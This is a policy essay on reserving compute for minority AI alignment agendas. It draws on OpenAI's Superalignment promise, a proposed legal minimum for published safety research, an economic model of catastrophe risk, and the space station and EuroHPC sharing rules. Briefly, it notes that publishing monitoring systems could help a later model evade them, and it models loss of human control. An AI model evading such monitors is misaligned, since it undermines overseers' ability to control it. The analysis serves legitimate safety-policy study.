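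The first two years of the table are close to what happened. Epoch AI estimates 17-fold growth over 2024 and 2025, slightly faster than the table's 16-fold growth. Dividing its end-of-2025 figure of 1.74 million H100-equivalents by 17 gives roughly 100,000 at the end of 2023. A fifth of that, if held fixed, would have fallen to 1.2 percent of the total by the end of 2025. OpenAI has since told investors that it adds capacity "rapidly and consistently", according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Tells Investors It Has Computing Advantage Over Anthropic* (2026). The last row of the table is less realistic, because few companies could double their compute eight times in four years. But even if OpenAI's total doubled only once a year, a fixed reserve would shrink from 20 percent to 1.25 percent in four years.

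There is a case for promising a fixed amount. Twenty thousand chips shared among 25 researchers is 800 each, which is already a lot. If the promise had been 20 percent of OpenAI's current total, a team of the same size would have had about 350,000 chips by the end of 2025, or 14,000 per person. OpenAI's leaders could reasonably have doubted that the team would use that many chips well, although a working automated researcher would have weakened that objection.

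A charter could combine the two methods by reserving a fixed number of chips or a modest percentage of the current total, whichever is larger. If OpenAI had promised the larger of 20,000 chips and 5 percent of current compute, the percentage would have become the larger amount after one year in the table, and the team would have had 80,000 chips after two years. If the company had shrunk, the team would still have been guaranteed 20,000 chips.

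"Secured" is ambiguous too. It could mean only the chips OpenAI was already using, or also include capacity that cloud companies had agreed to supply later. If those contracts covered three times as many chips as OpenAI was using, counting them would make the reserve four times as large.

### The period, the beneficiary and the budget

According to one of Kahn's sources, OpenAI never told the team how it would spread the compute over the four years. The team did not know whether to expect 20 percent each year, 5 percent each year, or 1 or 2 percent for the first three years and most of the total in the fourth.

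These readings would give the team very different amounts of compute. With a base of 100,000 chips, 20 percent a year would give the team 20,000 chips for four years, or 80,000 chip-years (a chip-year is one chip running for a year). Five percent a year would give it 20,000 chip-years in all. A schedule of 1 percent for three years and 17 percent in the fourth would give it the same total, but the team would have only 1,000 chips until July 2026. Under that schedule, OpenAI could have been on target while giving the team as little as the 1 to 2 percent attributed to the New Yorker.

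The four years do not end until July 2027, so if the promise was to alignment research in general, OpenAI could still claim that it would make up any shortfall. Making it up would be easy on the smaller reading of the promise, because the chips OpenAI had at the end of 2025 could supply 20,000 chip-years in a little over four days. An annual minimum would have exposed a shortfall in the first year, when there was still a team to benefit from correcting it.

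OpenAI and its critics also disagree about who the compute was for. The original post partly supports the company, because in the main text OpenAI promised compute for a research problem and said it expected many teams to work on it. A reader who saw only the summary could reasonably have thought the compute was for the new team. Altman's later wording, "safety efforts across the entire company", covers more than either the team or the research problem. In the original post, OpenAI said the team's work was in addition to its existing efforts to make products such as ChatGPT safer. If those efforts count towards the 20 percent, the company could meet some of its commitment with testing it would have done anyway.

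This broader definition suited a change in OpenAI's approach. After Leike resigned, Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, called for rigorous testing and "a very tight feedback loop". Kahn interpreted this as a shift in emphasis from theoretical approaches to the safety of future models to testing models under development. A promise of compute for "safety" could cover either approach, so a minority team would need the charter to name its agenda or to let an allocator outside the leadership choose agendas.

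OpenAI's leadership decided who got compute. The team had to compete for chips in each quarterly budget and then appeal to the same executives for more. Public promises put some pressure on those executives, but there was no separate pool of reserved chips to draw on. If the team's share had been set in the scheduler, any change a manager made to it would at least have left a record. Instead, managers could withhold compute by refusing requests.

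The announcement also didn't provide for public accounts, an outside auditor or compensation if OpenAI failed to deliver the compute. Legal claims may have been possible, but the announcement named nobody with a right to complain. Employees who knew how much compute OpenAI actually provided had reason to fear for their shares if they disclosed it.

The agreements that governed OpenAI's later restructuring require its public benefit corporation (a company with a stated public mission as well as a duty to investors) to publish annual reports on progress towards its mission. The campaign group Not For Private Gain (2026) complains that much of the information needed to judge compliance with the agreements is still not public. A useful report on a compute guarantee would give the chip-hours each team requested and received, and the total the project used to calculate the guaranteed share.

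### How far the case applies to a joint project

OpenAI made its promise voluntarily while competing with other companies for users and researchers. A joint project with no commercial rivals might find it easier to spare the chips. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* describes the company's September 2026 decision to pause training and evaluation of its most capable models as having "a real competitive cost". The company paused anyway, so competition does not always prevent a company from making sacrifices for safety. Ending commercial competition would also leave some pressure on the reserve, because a joint project's flagship run would still need chips and its members might fear a rival country.

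Superalignment was also an unusual minority team, because OpenAI's leaders had created it, praised it and put their chief scientist in charge, and it lost their support only later. A team that the leadership had opposed from the start might do worse under a similar promise, or better if the project's members had imposed the reserve and put someone other than the leadership in charge of it. OpenAI tried neither arrangement, so its failure is evidence against relying on goodwill but provides little evidence about how well a binding rule would work.

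The researchers at OpenAI could leave and get compute elsewhere, a protection that a joint project could remove. Sutskever, for example, later founded his own AI company, where he no longer needed Altman's approval for chips.

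## The 2026 proposal for a minimum share of published safety research

OpenAI promised compute for safety work, but outsiders could not check how much it delivered or what its researchers did with it. In August 2026, *How to pace the US frontier*, by the forecasting group AI Futures Project, proposed a law that would address both gaps by requiring leading US developers to spend a minimum share of their compute on safety research and publish the results. The group calls its proposals tentative. It wrote them in about a week, after more than 1,000 employees of frontier AI companies had asked the US government to help develop ways of deliberately pacing automated AI development.

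The safety minimum is part of a plan to slow the development of more capable models. As a stopgap, the government could order a complete pause, for instance by making companies use all their compute to serve customers. It could also forbid companies from automating AI research with any model less than nine months old, or cap the risk of catastrophe that outside assessors attribute to each company. Setting minimum shares of compute is the option that matters most for alignment research.

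### How the minimum shares would work

A company would have to use about 70 percent of its compute to run existing models for outside customers and about 25 percent for published safety research. It could use the remaining 5 percent to develop more capable models. Because the minimums are percentages, the amount of compute for safety research would grow with the company's total, unlike the fixed amount OpenAI promised in 2023.

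The customer minimum lets companies keep earning money while they do less research, but it has a loophole. An outside firm could buy access to a company's model, use it to generate training data and sell the data back to the company. Chips counted as serving customers would then be helping to train the next model. To prevent this, AI Futures Project proposes that companies agree not to buy AI-generated data or train on customer data.

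Auditors from the government or independent organisations would check the shares. They would have a privileged employee's access inside each company and could compare the company's claims with what its chips were doing. The group thinks interviews with whistleblowers might be enough if the penalties for cheating were harsh, but it prefers auditors. Technical methods of verifying compute use could supplement the audits.

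The group suggests starting the safety minimum at about 5 percent, low enough that little harm would follow even if companies spent all of it on capability research. Elsewhere, however, it recommends a pilot of 5 to 20 percent. The government would adjust the rules until the work seemed to improve safety without advancing capability too much, and then raise the minimum to about 25 percent.

A company could also meet the requirement by donating compute to outside AI safety nonprofits. AI Futures Project mentions this option only briefly and doesn't specify who would choose the nonprofits.

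A full pause could leave alignment researchers worse off than the minimum shares would. If 100 percent of the compute companies used had to serve customers, they would have to leave all other chips idle, including those of the safety teams. The group would like some safety research to continue during a pause, but thinks this would be hard to enforce because safety and capability research are difficult to tell apart.

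### Publication instead of a test for safety research

The difficulty comes from capability spillover, which occurs when safety research also makes models more powerful. For example, research on why a model loses track of its instructions during long tasks might help engineers both prevent dangerous mistakes and build a better product. AI Futures Project expects most research to be mixed in this way. Companies also know far more about their own experiments than a regulator does, so they could describe capability work as safety work with little risk of being contradicted.

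Publication would reduce the incentive to pass off other research as safety research. A company that used its safety share to find a faster training method would pay for the experiments and then have to share the method with its competitors. It would do better to keep such work in the 5 percent it could keep secret. An auditor would then mainly have to check that the company had published the work, which is easier than judging whether the work was about safety.

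Basing the rule on publication helps minority agendas in a way the group doesn't discuss. If somebody has to certify research as "safety", managers can exclude an unpopular agenda by arguing that it doesn't qualify. They can't use that argument if the rule depends on publication. Agent foundations researchers, for example, could qualify by publishing their mathematics even if the research director thought it irrelevant to real AI systems.

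The drawback is that safety research may become less relevant to the models a company uses. If researchers had to publish every line of code, the company might keep its production code and newest algorithms out of their experiments. The researchers would then study older or simpler systems, and their findings might not hold for current ones.

AI Futures Project's compromise would require researchers to publish all results, and all code except categories approved in advance, such as code that would reveal a model's architecture. Researchers could ask the auditors to let them withhold more in particular cases. The auditors would see the full records and would have instructions to make sure that any progress in capability was published.

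These restrictions would affect some agendas more than others. Theorists lose little by publishing everything. Interpretability researchers could reveal the design the company wants to hide if they described their results in detail. Control researchers face a further problem, because a published description of a monitoring system could help someone, or a later model, evade it. Both groups might spend a lot of time negotiating redactions.

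The group also describes an alternative without compulsory publication, which it considers competitive with its main proposal. Auditors would verify that the compute went to safety research, then estimate how much the company would gain by using any capability findings in its best models. The government could change the minimum as those gains rose or fell.

A joint project might need this alternative, because publication deters capability research only if the developer has rivals who can use the results. Under MacAskill's draft treaty, countries in good standing would agree not to train frontier models without permission, so they could not use a better training method at full scale even after it was published. The project would keep most of the benefit, and its managers could spend the safety share on capability research and lose little by publishing the results.

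If a powerful rival state remained outside the project, publishing would again risk helping a competitor, and the deterrent would return. But the project's members would have a strong security argument for redacting the results or abolishing the publication rule. A rule that worked well among competing American companies could therefore be weak or unpopular in a joint project.

*AI 2040: Plan A*, the group's earlier plan for an international slowdown, goes further by proposing what it calls total research transparency, in which developers make all AI research public, including capability research. AI Futures Project expects this to make an agreement easier to verify, bring more people into the discussion of safety and discourage capability research. It is less keen on the United States doing this alone, because American companies would give away their algorithms, though it says this depends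 on whether Chinese companies would steal them anyway.

Total transparency would help alignment researchers outside a joint project criticise its main approach, because they could read how the project trained its models and which experiments failed. They would still need chips to test an alternative approach.

### Who should give up the compute

In *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, Gan (2026), an economist at Texas A&M University, models a single AI laboratory that divides its compute among capability research, safety research and customers. In the reference case, capability research receives 50 percent, safety research 5 percent and customers 45 percent. A regulator in the model wants to raise the safety share and must decide whether to take the compute from customers or from capability research.

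The model covers the period from when AI can fully automate software engineering to when it outperforms top human experts at nearly all intellectual work, which takes 18 months at full speed. The laboratory's compute doubles every six months, and the pace of capability research rises with the square root of the compute it receives. If the laboratory halves the share of compute given to capability research, the pace drops to about 71 percent of what it would have been with the same AI and total compute, and the final stage arrives 4.1 months late.

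Safety research adds to a stock of knowledge, *S*. If safety receives a share *s* of compute, knowledge grows at this rate relative to the reference case:

½ + ½√(*s* / 5%)

Half the learning needs no dedicated compute, since researchers can learn from models already in use. Dedicated compute speeds up the other half, but with diminishing returns. Raising the safety share from 5 to 10 percent speeds up learning overall by about 21 percent, and raising it from 5 percent to AI Futures Project's 25 percent speeds it up by about 62 percent.

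The monthly risk of catastrophe, by which Gan means a permanent loss of human control over AI, is

[*h*(*F*) + *k*(*F*)*u*] × e^(−*S*)

*F* is the level of capability and *u* is the pace at which it rises. *h* is the risk from operating a model at that level for a month, and *k* is the risk from each further gain in capability. Knowledge, *S*, reduces both risks. Each time *S* grows by about 0.69 (the natural logarithm of 2), all later risks halve. Slower capability research gives knowledge more time to build up, but also means more months of operating each dangerous model.

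In the main case, the regulator can reduce service to customers by at most 11.5 percent of the value they would have received over the 18 months, and no capability milestone may arrive more than 12 months late. If the whole increase in safety's share comes from customers' share and the shares stay constant over time, safety's share can rise to 14.8 percent while customers' share falls to 35.2 percent. This lowers the probability of catastrophe from 75 to 57.7 percent.

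Gan assumed these probabilities rather than estimating them from data. Gan takes the 75 percent full-speed probability from an example by AI Futures Project and sets the productivity of safety research so that a 12-month pause at the start would reduce that probability to 40 percent. The comparison between customers and capability research doesn't depend on the 75 percent figure (the result is the same at 25 percent), but it does depend on other assumptions, such as how quickly extra service becomes less valuable to customers.

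Whether the compute should come from customers or capability research depends largely on whether customers can use the chips freed at the end, when capability research no longer needs its half of the compute. If they can, every month of delay deprives them of a large improvement in service, so taking chips from capability research does a lot of harm. If they can't, they lose much less from delay. In the main case, taking chips from customers does less harm if their final share of the compute exceeds 63.5 percent. Otherwise, taking them from capability research does less harm.

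The answer also changes if capability research already takes more than about 64 percent of compute, because taking a chip from it then causes less delay. Judging by its accounts, Anthropic may have passed this point. Serving paying customers took at most 27 percent of its compute spending in the first half of 2026, which leaves at least 73 percent for everything else. Gan concludes that, on those figures, extra safety compute should come from capability research.

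That conclusion depends on details the accounts omit. Tom's Hardware estimates that free users accounted for up to 7 percent of compute spending, which leaves at least 66 percent for training, research and the company's own use of its models. If internal use outside research exceeded a few percentage points, capability research could be below 64 percent, and customers might again be the cheaper source.

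Gan also finds that safety compute is more useful early, because knowledge gained at the start reduces risk for the whole period. If the regulator can vary the shares over time, the best customer-funded plan starts with more than a third of compute in safety and lowers that share to 5 percent halfway to the final capability level. This plan reduces the probability of catastrophe to 51.0 percent at the same cost to customers.

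AI Futures Project gives a reason to put in more effort later, when smarter AI systems can help with alignment research. Gan's main case leaves out this help. In it, more advanced models speed up capability research tenfold for the same compute but don't change the productivity of safety research. Gan calculates that safety research would have to become more than about three times as productive over the period before the case for starting early could reverse. If AI helped alignment researchers as much as it helped capability researchers, the gain would exceed that threshold. A charter that gave minority teams most of their compute in the early years would therefore rest on the assumption that safety research won't speed up that much.

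### Fixing a share before anyone knows what works

The founders of a joint project would have to write a guarantee before they knew how productive safety research would be. Gan studies a similar problem, in which a regulator chooses constant shares and must keep them in 13 cases. The cases differ in how quickly safety research produces knowledge, how well that knowledge carries over to more capable models, and whether danger continues after the final stage. In three of them, safety research also advances capability. Gan compares the probability of catastrophe under the chosen shares with the lowest probability a regulator could achieve if they knew the true case in advance.

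| | Largest cost without spillover | Largest cost with spillover |
|---|---|---|
| Main assumptions | 0.28 percentage points | 4.8 to 8.4 points, depending on the budget and on how much compute customers can use |
| Twelve variants of the assumptions | 1.13 points | 7.2 to 10.7 points |

Without spillover, the regulator loses very little by committing early. Safety research then doesn't affect when new capabilities arrive, so the regulator knows in advance how much delay and lost service each set of shares would cause. The most protective shares within the limits on both are also nearly the same whether or not safety research proves productive.

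Spillover increases the disadvantage of committing early. If safety research also speeds up capability, taking compute from capability research causes less delay than the regulator expected, and a better-informed regulator would have used this slack for more safety research. The 4.8 to 8.4 points are therefore mostly a missed opportunity. In one of the main cases, adding spillover raises the probability of catastrophe under the fixed shares only from 58.1 to 58.7 percent, but a regulator who had known about the spillover could have lowered it to about 53.2 percent.

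AI Futures Project's split of 70, 25 and 5 percent would cut capability research to a tenth of Gan's reference share. Under Gan's equations without spillover, this would delay the final stage by about 15 months, which breaks the 12-month limit. In the cases with spillover, a chip used for safety research adds a fifth as much to capability as a chip used for capability research, and the delay is about 10 months, which meets the limit. AI Futures Project makes the same assumption about spillover when it counts the 25 percent safety share as equivalent to an extra 5 percent for capability. With or without spillover, customers would wait so long for better models that the split would exceed even the largest limit on lost service that Gan tests. But because of the five-month difference in delay, a regulator who misjudged spillover could reject a rule that met the 12-month limit, or adopt one that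 gave a rival more time than intended.

The fixed shares can leave the laboratory unsafe even when committing to them early does little harm. If all safety research produced knowledge at a quarter of the assumed rate, the probability of catastrophe at full speed would be 97.9 percent, and the fixed shares would reduce it only to 96.8 percent. Few informed regulators could do much better with the same budget, so a regulator's ignorance would add almost nothing to the risk.

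The model also doesn't include competing alignment agendas. It assumes that all safety compute adds to the same stock of knowledge, so a chip used on a mistaken theory does as much good as one used on a correct theory. Gan's results therefore support fixing an overall safety share in advance, at least where spillover is small or measurable, but they provide no evidence about how to divide that share among agendas.

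### What laboratories can measure now

Gan assumes that a regulator can see how the laboratory divides its compute. Current accounts fall well short of this. In September 2026 Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposed that companies report three things: how they allocate compute, how much AI research AI systems perform, and how well people oversee AI agents. The company's estimate that safety received 6 percent of research compute covers only 13 to 20 July and, according to Gan, relied on best-effort labels.

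Those labels depend on a rule for mixed work. When compute advanced safety and capability equally, Anthropic counted it as capability compute and therefore described its safety figure as conservative, according to Soni's Reuters report *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work*. If most research is a mixture, as AI Futures Project expects, a different rule could produce a much larger safety figure from the same week of work, and a company that had to meet a legal minimum would have a strong reason to prefer that rule.

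Journalists interpreted the post's other figure, 12 percent, differently. Soni reports that safety's share rose to 12 percent for research carried out by AI. Ghaffary, in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development*, similarly gives a range of 6 to 12 percent depending on the type of research, but describes the work as safety monitoring. EconoTimes takes the 12 percent to be the share of research compute used by all AI-driven research. If Soni and Ghaffary are right, it is a mistake to conclude that AI-driven research used twice as much compute as safety work. It also matters whether the 6 percent covers research or monitoring, since a company could run more monitoring without funding any new research.

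Anthropic's share filing of October 2026 is of little help. The company runs its compute as one pool and, in a passage Gan quotes, says it plans and assesses that pool "on a total basis rather than by individual workload". This makes commercial sense because managers can move chips to wherever they are most useful that day. But a company that plans this way has no routine record of how much compute alignment research received, let alone how much went to each agenda.

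A rough comparison is still possible if the split in the July week is applied to the first half of the year.

| | Customers | Safety research | Capability research and other uses |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Futures Project's minimums | 70% | 25% | 5% |
| Gan's reference case | 45% | 5% | 50% |
| Gan's best constant shares if customers pay | 35% | 15% | 50% |
| Anthropic, first half of 2026 | at most 34%, including free users | about 4% | about 62%, including internal use |

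To meet the AI Futures Project's minimums, Anthropic would have to increase safety's share of compute about sixfold and double its customers' share. Anthropic's row is based on spending rather than chip-hours and could easily be wrong by several percentage points, but the gap is far larger than that.

Outside auditors could improve these figures. Anthropic plans to embed evaluators from several organisations and give them access comparable to that of its internal risk assessment teams. They would monitor the measurements in its September post, including compute allocation. The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the share filing as a commitment to accept these evaluators unilaterally, but to make any other slowdown conditional on the rest of the industry joining in. Six AI and chip companies signed a voluntary accord at the White House in September 2026 that also provides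 for independent auditors, but Gan points out that it sets no share of compute for safety.

Giving auditors access doesn't guarantee that the public will learn much. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, had extensive access to Anthropic for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Anthropic had the right to redact non-public information, and it redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR could publish its main conclusions about risk and disclose that the redactions had occurred, but readers could not check much of the reasoning.

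Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic cofounder, accepted that criticism. In a statement quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he said the information was commercially sensitive and could give others "a roadmap" for going faster. METR was studying the speed of AI research, not a safety share, so the case is only indirect evidence about the publication rule, but it shows a company withholding details of its capability progress. Under AI Futures Project's rule, companies would have to publish such progress whenever it came from their safety compute. A legal minimum would need to give auditors, not the company, the final decision on redactions.

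### What the minimum would give to dissenting researchers

A 25 percent minimum for safety research could give minority agendas less compute than the 5 percent reserve considered earlier for the project with a million chips. The project could comply by putting all 250,000 safety chips into the agenda its leaders favoured and publishing everything. Auditors would have no grounds to object, because the AI Futures Project wants them to check the amount of compute and the publication of results, and gives them no role in choosing between research programmes. The European plan's 25 percent for foundational research has the same weakness.

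The publication rule would still help researchers whose own ideas had received no support. They could look for errors in the majority's experiments, rerun its code on a smaller scale and point out failures that managers might have preferred to overlook. A good criticism might eventually persuade the leadership to fund an alternative, though the leadership would not have to.

One variant could make matters worse. AI Futures Project suggests that a government could ban safety research on all compute outside the published share, as a way to enforce limits on which models companies use for capability research. The minimum share would then also be the maximum, so a manager who supported a minority team from her own budget would be breaking the rules.

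Donating compute to outside nonprofits would help dissenters most directly, because the recipients have their own managers and can decide which theory of alignment to pursue. It would also restore the chance to leave and continue the work elsewhere, which a joint project takes away. If the project had to donate a fifth of its safety minimum, nonprofits would receive 50,000 chips, as many as the whole reserve in the earlier example.

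Strict publication rules might make companies more willing to donate the safety share to nonprofits. A company that uses the share itself risks exposing its production code, which a nonprofit running its own experiments wouldn't have. But companies would be giving up a valuable resource, since 250,000 chips would cost between $3.3 billion and $6.6 billion a year at the rental prices Denain and Wu use. Few alignment nonprofits are likely to have the engineers to use more than a small part of those chips.

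As written, though, the proposal leaves donation optional. A joint project could donate nothing, or give everything to a nonprofit whose researchers agreed with its leadership. To protect minority agendas, the law would have to require some donation and let someone independent of the project choose the recipients. Even then, the nonprofits would receive only chips. AI Futures Project's proposal doesn't require companies to share model weights with them, so an outside team could test its ideas on public models or models it had trained itself, but not on the system it was worried about.

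## Fixed shares of a shared facility: the International Space Station

A law that reserves compute for safety research in general leaves open who picks the research. The governments behind the International Space Station settled a similar question by giving each partner a fixed percentage of the station's research capacity and letting it choose its own experiments.

The partners are the United States, Russia, Japan, Canada and eleven European governments that act as one partner through the European Space Agency (ESA). In January 1998 they signed an Intergovernmental Agreement, whose full text is a schedule to the Government of Canada's *Civil International Space Station Agreement Implementation Act* (1999). Under the agreement, partners earn the right to use the station by providing parts of it. The percentages appear only in separate memoranda between the US space agency, NASA, and each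 of the other partners. NASA and the Canadian Space Agency's *Memorandum of Understanding* (1998) gives the figures for every partner, and NASA and ESA's *MoU on Space Station Cooperation* (1998) gives the same ones. Japan's memorandum is NASA and the Government of Japan's *MoU on Space Station Cooperation* (1998).

### Percentages of laboratory space, power and crew time

| | NASA | Japan | ESA | Canada |
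|---|---|---|---|---|
| Space in NASA's laboratories | 97.7% | – | – | 2.3% |
| Space in the European laboratory | 46.7% | – | 51% | 2.3% |
| Space in the Japanese laboratory | 46.7% | 51% | – | 2.3% |
| Power for research | 76.6% | 12.8% | 8.3% | 2.3% |
| Crew time for research, with a crew of seven | 76.6% | 12.8% | 8.3% | 2.3% |
| Shared running costs | 76.6% | 12.8% | 8.3% | 2.3% |

The table omits Russia because Russia keeps all of its own laboratory space and nearly all the power it generates. With a crew of seven, Russia would have the working time of three people, and the other partners would share the time of the remaining four. While the crew had only three people, NASA and Russia would split research time equally until the other partners' shares began.

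Europe and Japan built laboratories that depend on NASA for power, cooling and communications. In return, each gave up 49 percent of its laboratory. Canada built no laboratory, but its robotic arm helps to assemble and maintain the station, and this earned it the equivalent of 2.3 percent of the space in the other partners' laboratories. The memoranda contain no formula for calculating the 2.3 percent. Thirkettle (2013), in *NASA, ESA, and the International Space Station*, describes the shares as the result of "negotiated relative contribution evaluations". He managed ESA's part of the programme, so he was well placed to know how much bargaining this involved.

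Each partner in the table also pays a percentage of the shared running costs equal to its percentage of the power. According to the Office of the Auditor General of Canada's *Space Station program* (2002), Canada committed C$1.22 billion under the 1998 agreement for the right to use up to 2.3 percent of the station's capabilities. An alignment team has no such payment to offer, so its share would need a different justification.

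Each partner's share applies to a fixed list of hardware. If one partner later adds a laboratory, the others get no automatic right to use it. This matters little for a station that grows slowly after assembly, but a joint AI project's treaty would need to extend each share to new data centres as they opened, to avoid the fixed base that weakened OpenAI's promise.

### How partners use and trade their shares

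Every year, each partner draws up a plan for using its share five years ahead. If the plan stays within the share and has no technical or operational conflict with another partner's plan, it is approved automatically, whether or not NASA thinks the experiments are worthwhile. This is probably the most useful rule in the memoranda for a minority agenda, although five years is far too long to plan ahead in AI research. A joint project could apply the same rule to plans that teams submit every quarter.

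When plans clash, a panel with one member from each partner tries to reach consensus. If it fails, the question goes to a board that NASA chairs, and the chair can decide most technical matters if the board deadlocks. Although the United States leads daily operations, the board cannot change the rights that the memoranda grant, and nobody can amend a partner's percentage without that partner's written consent. Under MacAskill's draft treaty, by contrast, the United States could create or abolish a research reserve with its own votes alone.

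Partners may also barter or sell any part of their shares, and they have bartered for much else on the station. Thirkettle recounts that ESA supplied two of the station's connecting modules and other goods in exchange for the launch of its Columbus laboratory. ESA also supplied an observation module, a sealed cabinet for experiments and a freezer in exchange for use of the station before Columbus was in orbit. In a separate memorandum on this early use, NASA and ESA agreed only that NASA would use "all reasonable efforts" to provide it, a weaker commitment than a percentage.

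With barter, one of the five minority teams in the earlier example could run an experiment on the scale of GPT-4, which none of them could do with only its own 10,000 chips. The team could borrow 5,000 chips from each of the other four and have 30,000 for 90 days. It would then owe 1.8 million chip-days, which it could return by lending out all 10,000 of its own chips for 180 days. After those nine months, each team would have received its full share.

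Canada's right to send astronauts works in a similar way, because 2.3 percent of a crew is less than one seat. The memoranda let partners receive their seats over time, so not every crew has to match the percentages. With four seats to share and stays of six months, Canada would earn a flight about once every five and a half years. A charter could likewise let a small team save its chip-hours for one large run.

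Selling compute is riskier for a minority agenda than lending it. In a year when budgets are tight, a team's sponsor could sell the team's chips back to the flagship run, and the team would have no share left to defend. A charter could allow loans between research teams but forbid sales to the main programme.

Disputes go first to consultation between officials, then to the heads of the agencies and, if a partner asks, to governments. If talks fail, the partners concerned may use conciliation, mediation or arbitration, but only in a form they agree on. NASA and its partners generally carry out a contested decision while they argue about it, but a partner may refuse, during consultations, to implement a board decision on the hardware it provided. Canada could hold back its robotic arm this way, whereas a research team whose work runs on the project's chips has nothing comparable to withhold.

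### When the whole station had less to share

The percentages apply only to the crew time left after assembling and maintaining the station. In 2003, a crew of three had only 10 hours a week for experiments, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Space Station May Hang in Balance*. NASA's half would have been five hours. If Canada's 2.3 percent had come out of that half, Canada would have had about seven minutes a week.

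The crew was this small because in 2001 NASA, facing a cost overrun of $5 billion, cancelled the living quarters and the lifeboat that would have allowed seven people to stay on board. Thirkettle writes that the other partners could follow NASA's review but had no real opportunity to influence it. Europe had spent more than $100 million on the lifeboat and its predecessor and received no compensation. Some European governments questioned whether to stay in the programme, and Thirkettle credits the Intergovernmental Agreement's status as a formal treaty in Europe with keeping them in. Every partner kept its full percentage share, but the cancellations removed much of the crew time that the shares were meant to divide.

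In February 2003, the space shuttle Columbia broke up on its return to Earth, and NASA grounded the remaining shuttles. Only the smaller Russian spacecraft could carry crews and supplies. The Congressional Research Service (2003) reports that all the partners agreed to reduce the crew temporarily from three to two to save supplies. By September, GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, said the station was in "survival mode", with assembly at a standstill and research further delayed.

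A simple calculation shows why research was so exposed. Suppose three people each work 40 hours a week and upkeep takes 110 of their 120 hours, leaving 10 for research. Two people have only 80 hours between them, so unless upkeep falls by more than 30 hours, there is no research time left and every partner's percentage share of it amounts to zero hours.

Whether small partners still received their percentages depended partly on whether their shares had begun. Europe's could begin only once Columbus was working in orbit, so ESA had no claim to its 8.3 percent during the crisis. The accident delayed the launch by three years and added considerable cost. ESA then had to negotiate for an earlier place in the assembly sequence, which NASA's management granted despite its engineers' reluctance. Columbus flew in February 2008. Canada was in a better position because its share could begin after tests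 of the arm, which had reached the station in 2001.

The clearest figure for a small partner's actual use comes from a calmer period. The Canadian Space Agency's *Summary of the evaluation of Human space missions and ISS Utilization* reports that Canada used, on average, 116 percent of the crew time planned for its research. The full report, *Evaluation of Human Space Missions and International Space Station Utilization*, covers 2013 to 2018 and confirms that the entitlement was still 2.3 percent. This is good evidence that a small partner can get its share when the facility is working well, but it does not show whether Canada received 2.3 percent of the research time in 2003.

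A joint AI project could reproduce the station's weakness if it defined the minority share as a percentage of the chips left over after other uses. Suppose the project has a million chips, uses 500,000 for its flagship run and 400,000 to serve users, and gives minority teams 5 percent of the remaining 100,000, or 5,000 chips. If the leadership adds 50,000 chips to the flagship run, the reserve falls to 2,500, though the project still keeps to 5 percent. A reserve of 5 percent of all chips would stay at 50,000.

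### Could a member hold a share for a research agenda?

Canada's small share lasted partly because the other partners needed Canada. The Intergovernmental Agreement calls Canada's contribution "an essential part" of the station. If Canada withdrew, it would have to ensure that the United States could keep using its hardware, including its robotic arm, in return for compensation. But Canada could bargain over its continued participation. *Canada backs ISS extension to 2024, gains two crew slots* (Clark, 2015) reported that Canada obtained two astronaut flights as it announced support for keeping the station in operation. Thirkettle concludes more generally that a partner whose contribution is merely "nice to have" loses influence when times are hard.

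A minority agenda is usually in that weaker position, because the project's leaders doubt they need it. A control team might become essential by building monitoring the project could not run without. But the leaders would then have good reason to fund the team anyway, and its work would hardly count as a minority agenda.

The agenda would be in a stronger position if a member state held compute and passed it on. ESA is a partial precedent, since it holds one share for eleven governments. MacAskill's draft gives members no compute of their own. If it allocated compute in proportion to votes, the eight smaller founding members would together have 15 percent, or an average of 18,750 chips each in a project with a million chips. One willing member with an average share could support a team of the size considered earlier with little more than half of it.

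This would restore some choice of backers. If each of eight members independently had a 20 percent chance of backing an unusual agenda, the same chance used earlier for five separate companies, the agenda would have an 83 percent chance of finding at least one backer. That chance would be lower if the members' ministries consulted the same experts. A researcher whom the project's director had turned down could apply to the Japanese or Dutch government, and because plans would be approved automatically, the director could not reject her a second time on scientific grounds.

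The difficulty is that the share would belong to the state. Each partner in the station selects its own users and may later choose different ones. A new science minister could move the chips to a national AI company, or trade them for something voters care about more than agent foundations. The researchers would depend on a government instead of the project's leadership, though they could look for support from another government if that one lost interest.

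An outside research institute would be a steadier holder if its own charter committed it to neglected approaches. It would also be weaker, because it would contribute neither hardware nor money. Under the station's agreements, an institute cannot be a partner. It can use the station if a partner selects it, but an institute from a country outside the partnership also needs every partner's consent. Only partners can call for consultations between governments, so an institute that lost its time on the station would have to persuade a partner to take up its case.

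A joint project could combine the two by having a member hold the share while an institute chose the teams. The treaty would require the member to pass on a stated part of its chips and forbid it to sell them or reclaim them for other work. If the project's leadership cut the allocation, the member could complain as a party to the treaty. If the member broke the arrangement, the institute would need its own right to complain, which the station's agreements don't give any user.

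## European supercomputers: legal shares of computing time and emergency claims

European governments divide computing time on supercomputers, much as the space station's partners divided laboratory space, power and crew time. The law that governs this division also lets the European Union claim computing time in an emergency.

The European High Performance Computing Joint Undertaking, or EuroHPC, is an EU body founded in 2018 that buys supercomputers together with national governments. National computing centres operate the machines. The main rules are in *Council Regulation (EU) 2021/1173* (2021), which the Council of the European Union amended in 2024 and 2026, largely because of AI.

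### Dividing a machine between the Union and its hosts

The Union's percentage of a machine's time matches the percentage of the cost that it pays, up to a ceiling.

| Type of machine | Costs that count | Most the Union can get |
|---|---|---|
| High-end or built for AI | Buying and running it | 50% |
| Mid-range | Buying and running it | 35% |
| Industrial-grade | Buying it | 35% |
| AI gigafactory (since 2026) | Buying its computing equipment | About 17% |

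On the high-end and mid-range machines, the host country receives the rest of the computing time. Countries that host a machine together agree among themselves how to divide their part. On LUMI, a supercomputer in Finland, EuroHPC has half the time and Sweden has 3.5 percent, according to *EuroHPC JU systems access policies and procedures* (Axner, 2021). Sweden's share was worth about 20 petaflops (a petaflop is a thousand trillion operations a second), more than the whole of Dardel, a Swedish supercomputer. A researcher in a host country can therefore apply for time on the same machine both to EuroHPC and at home.

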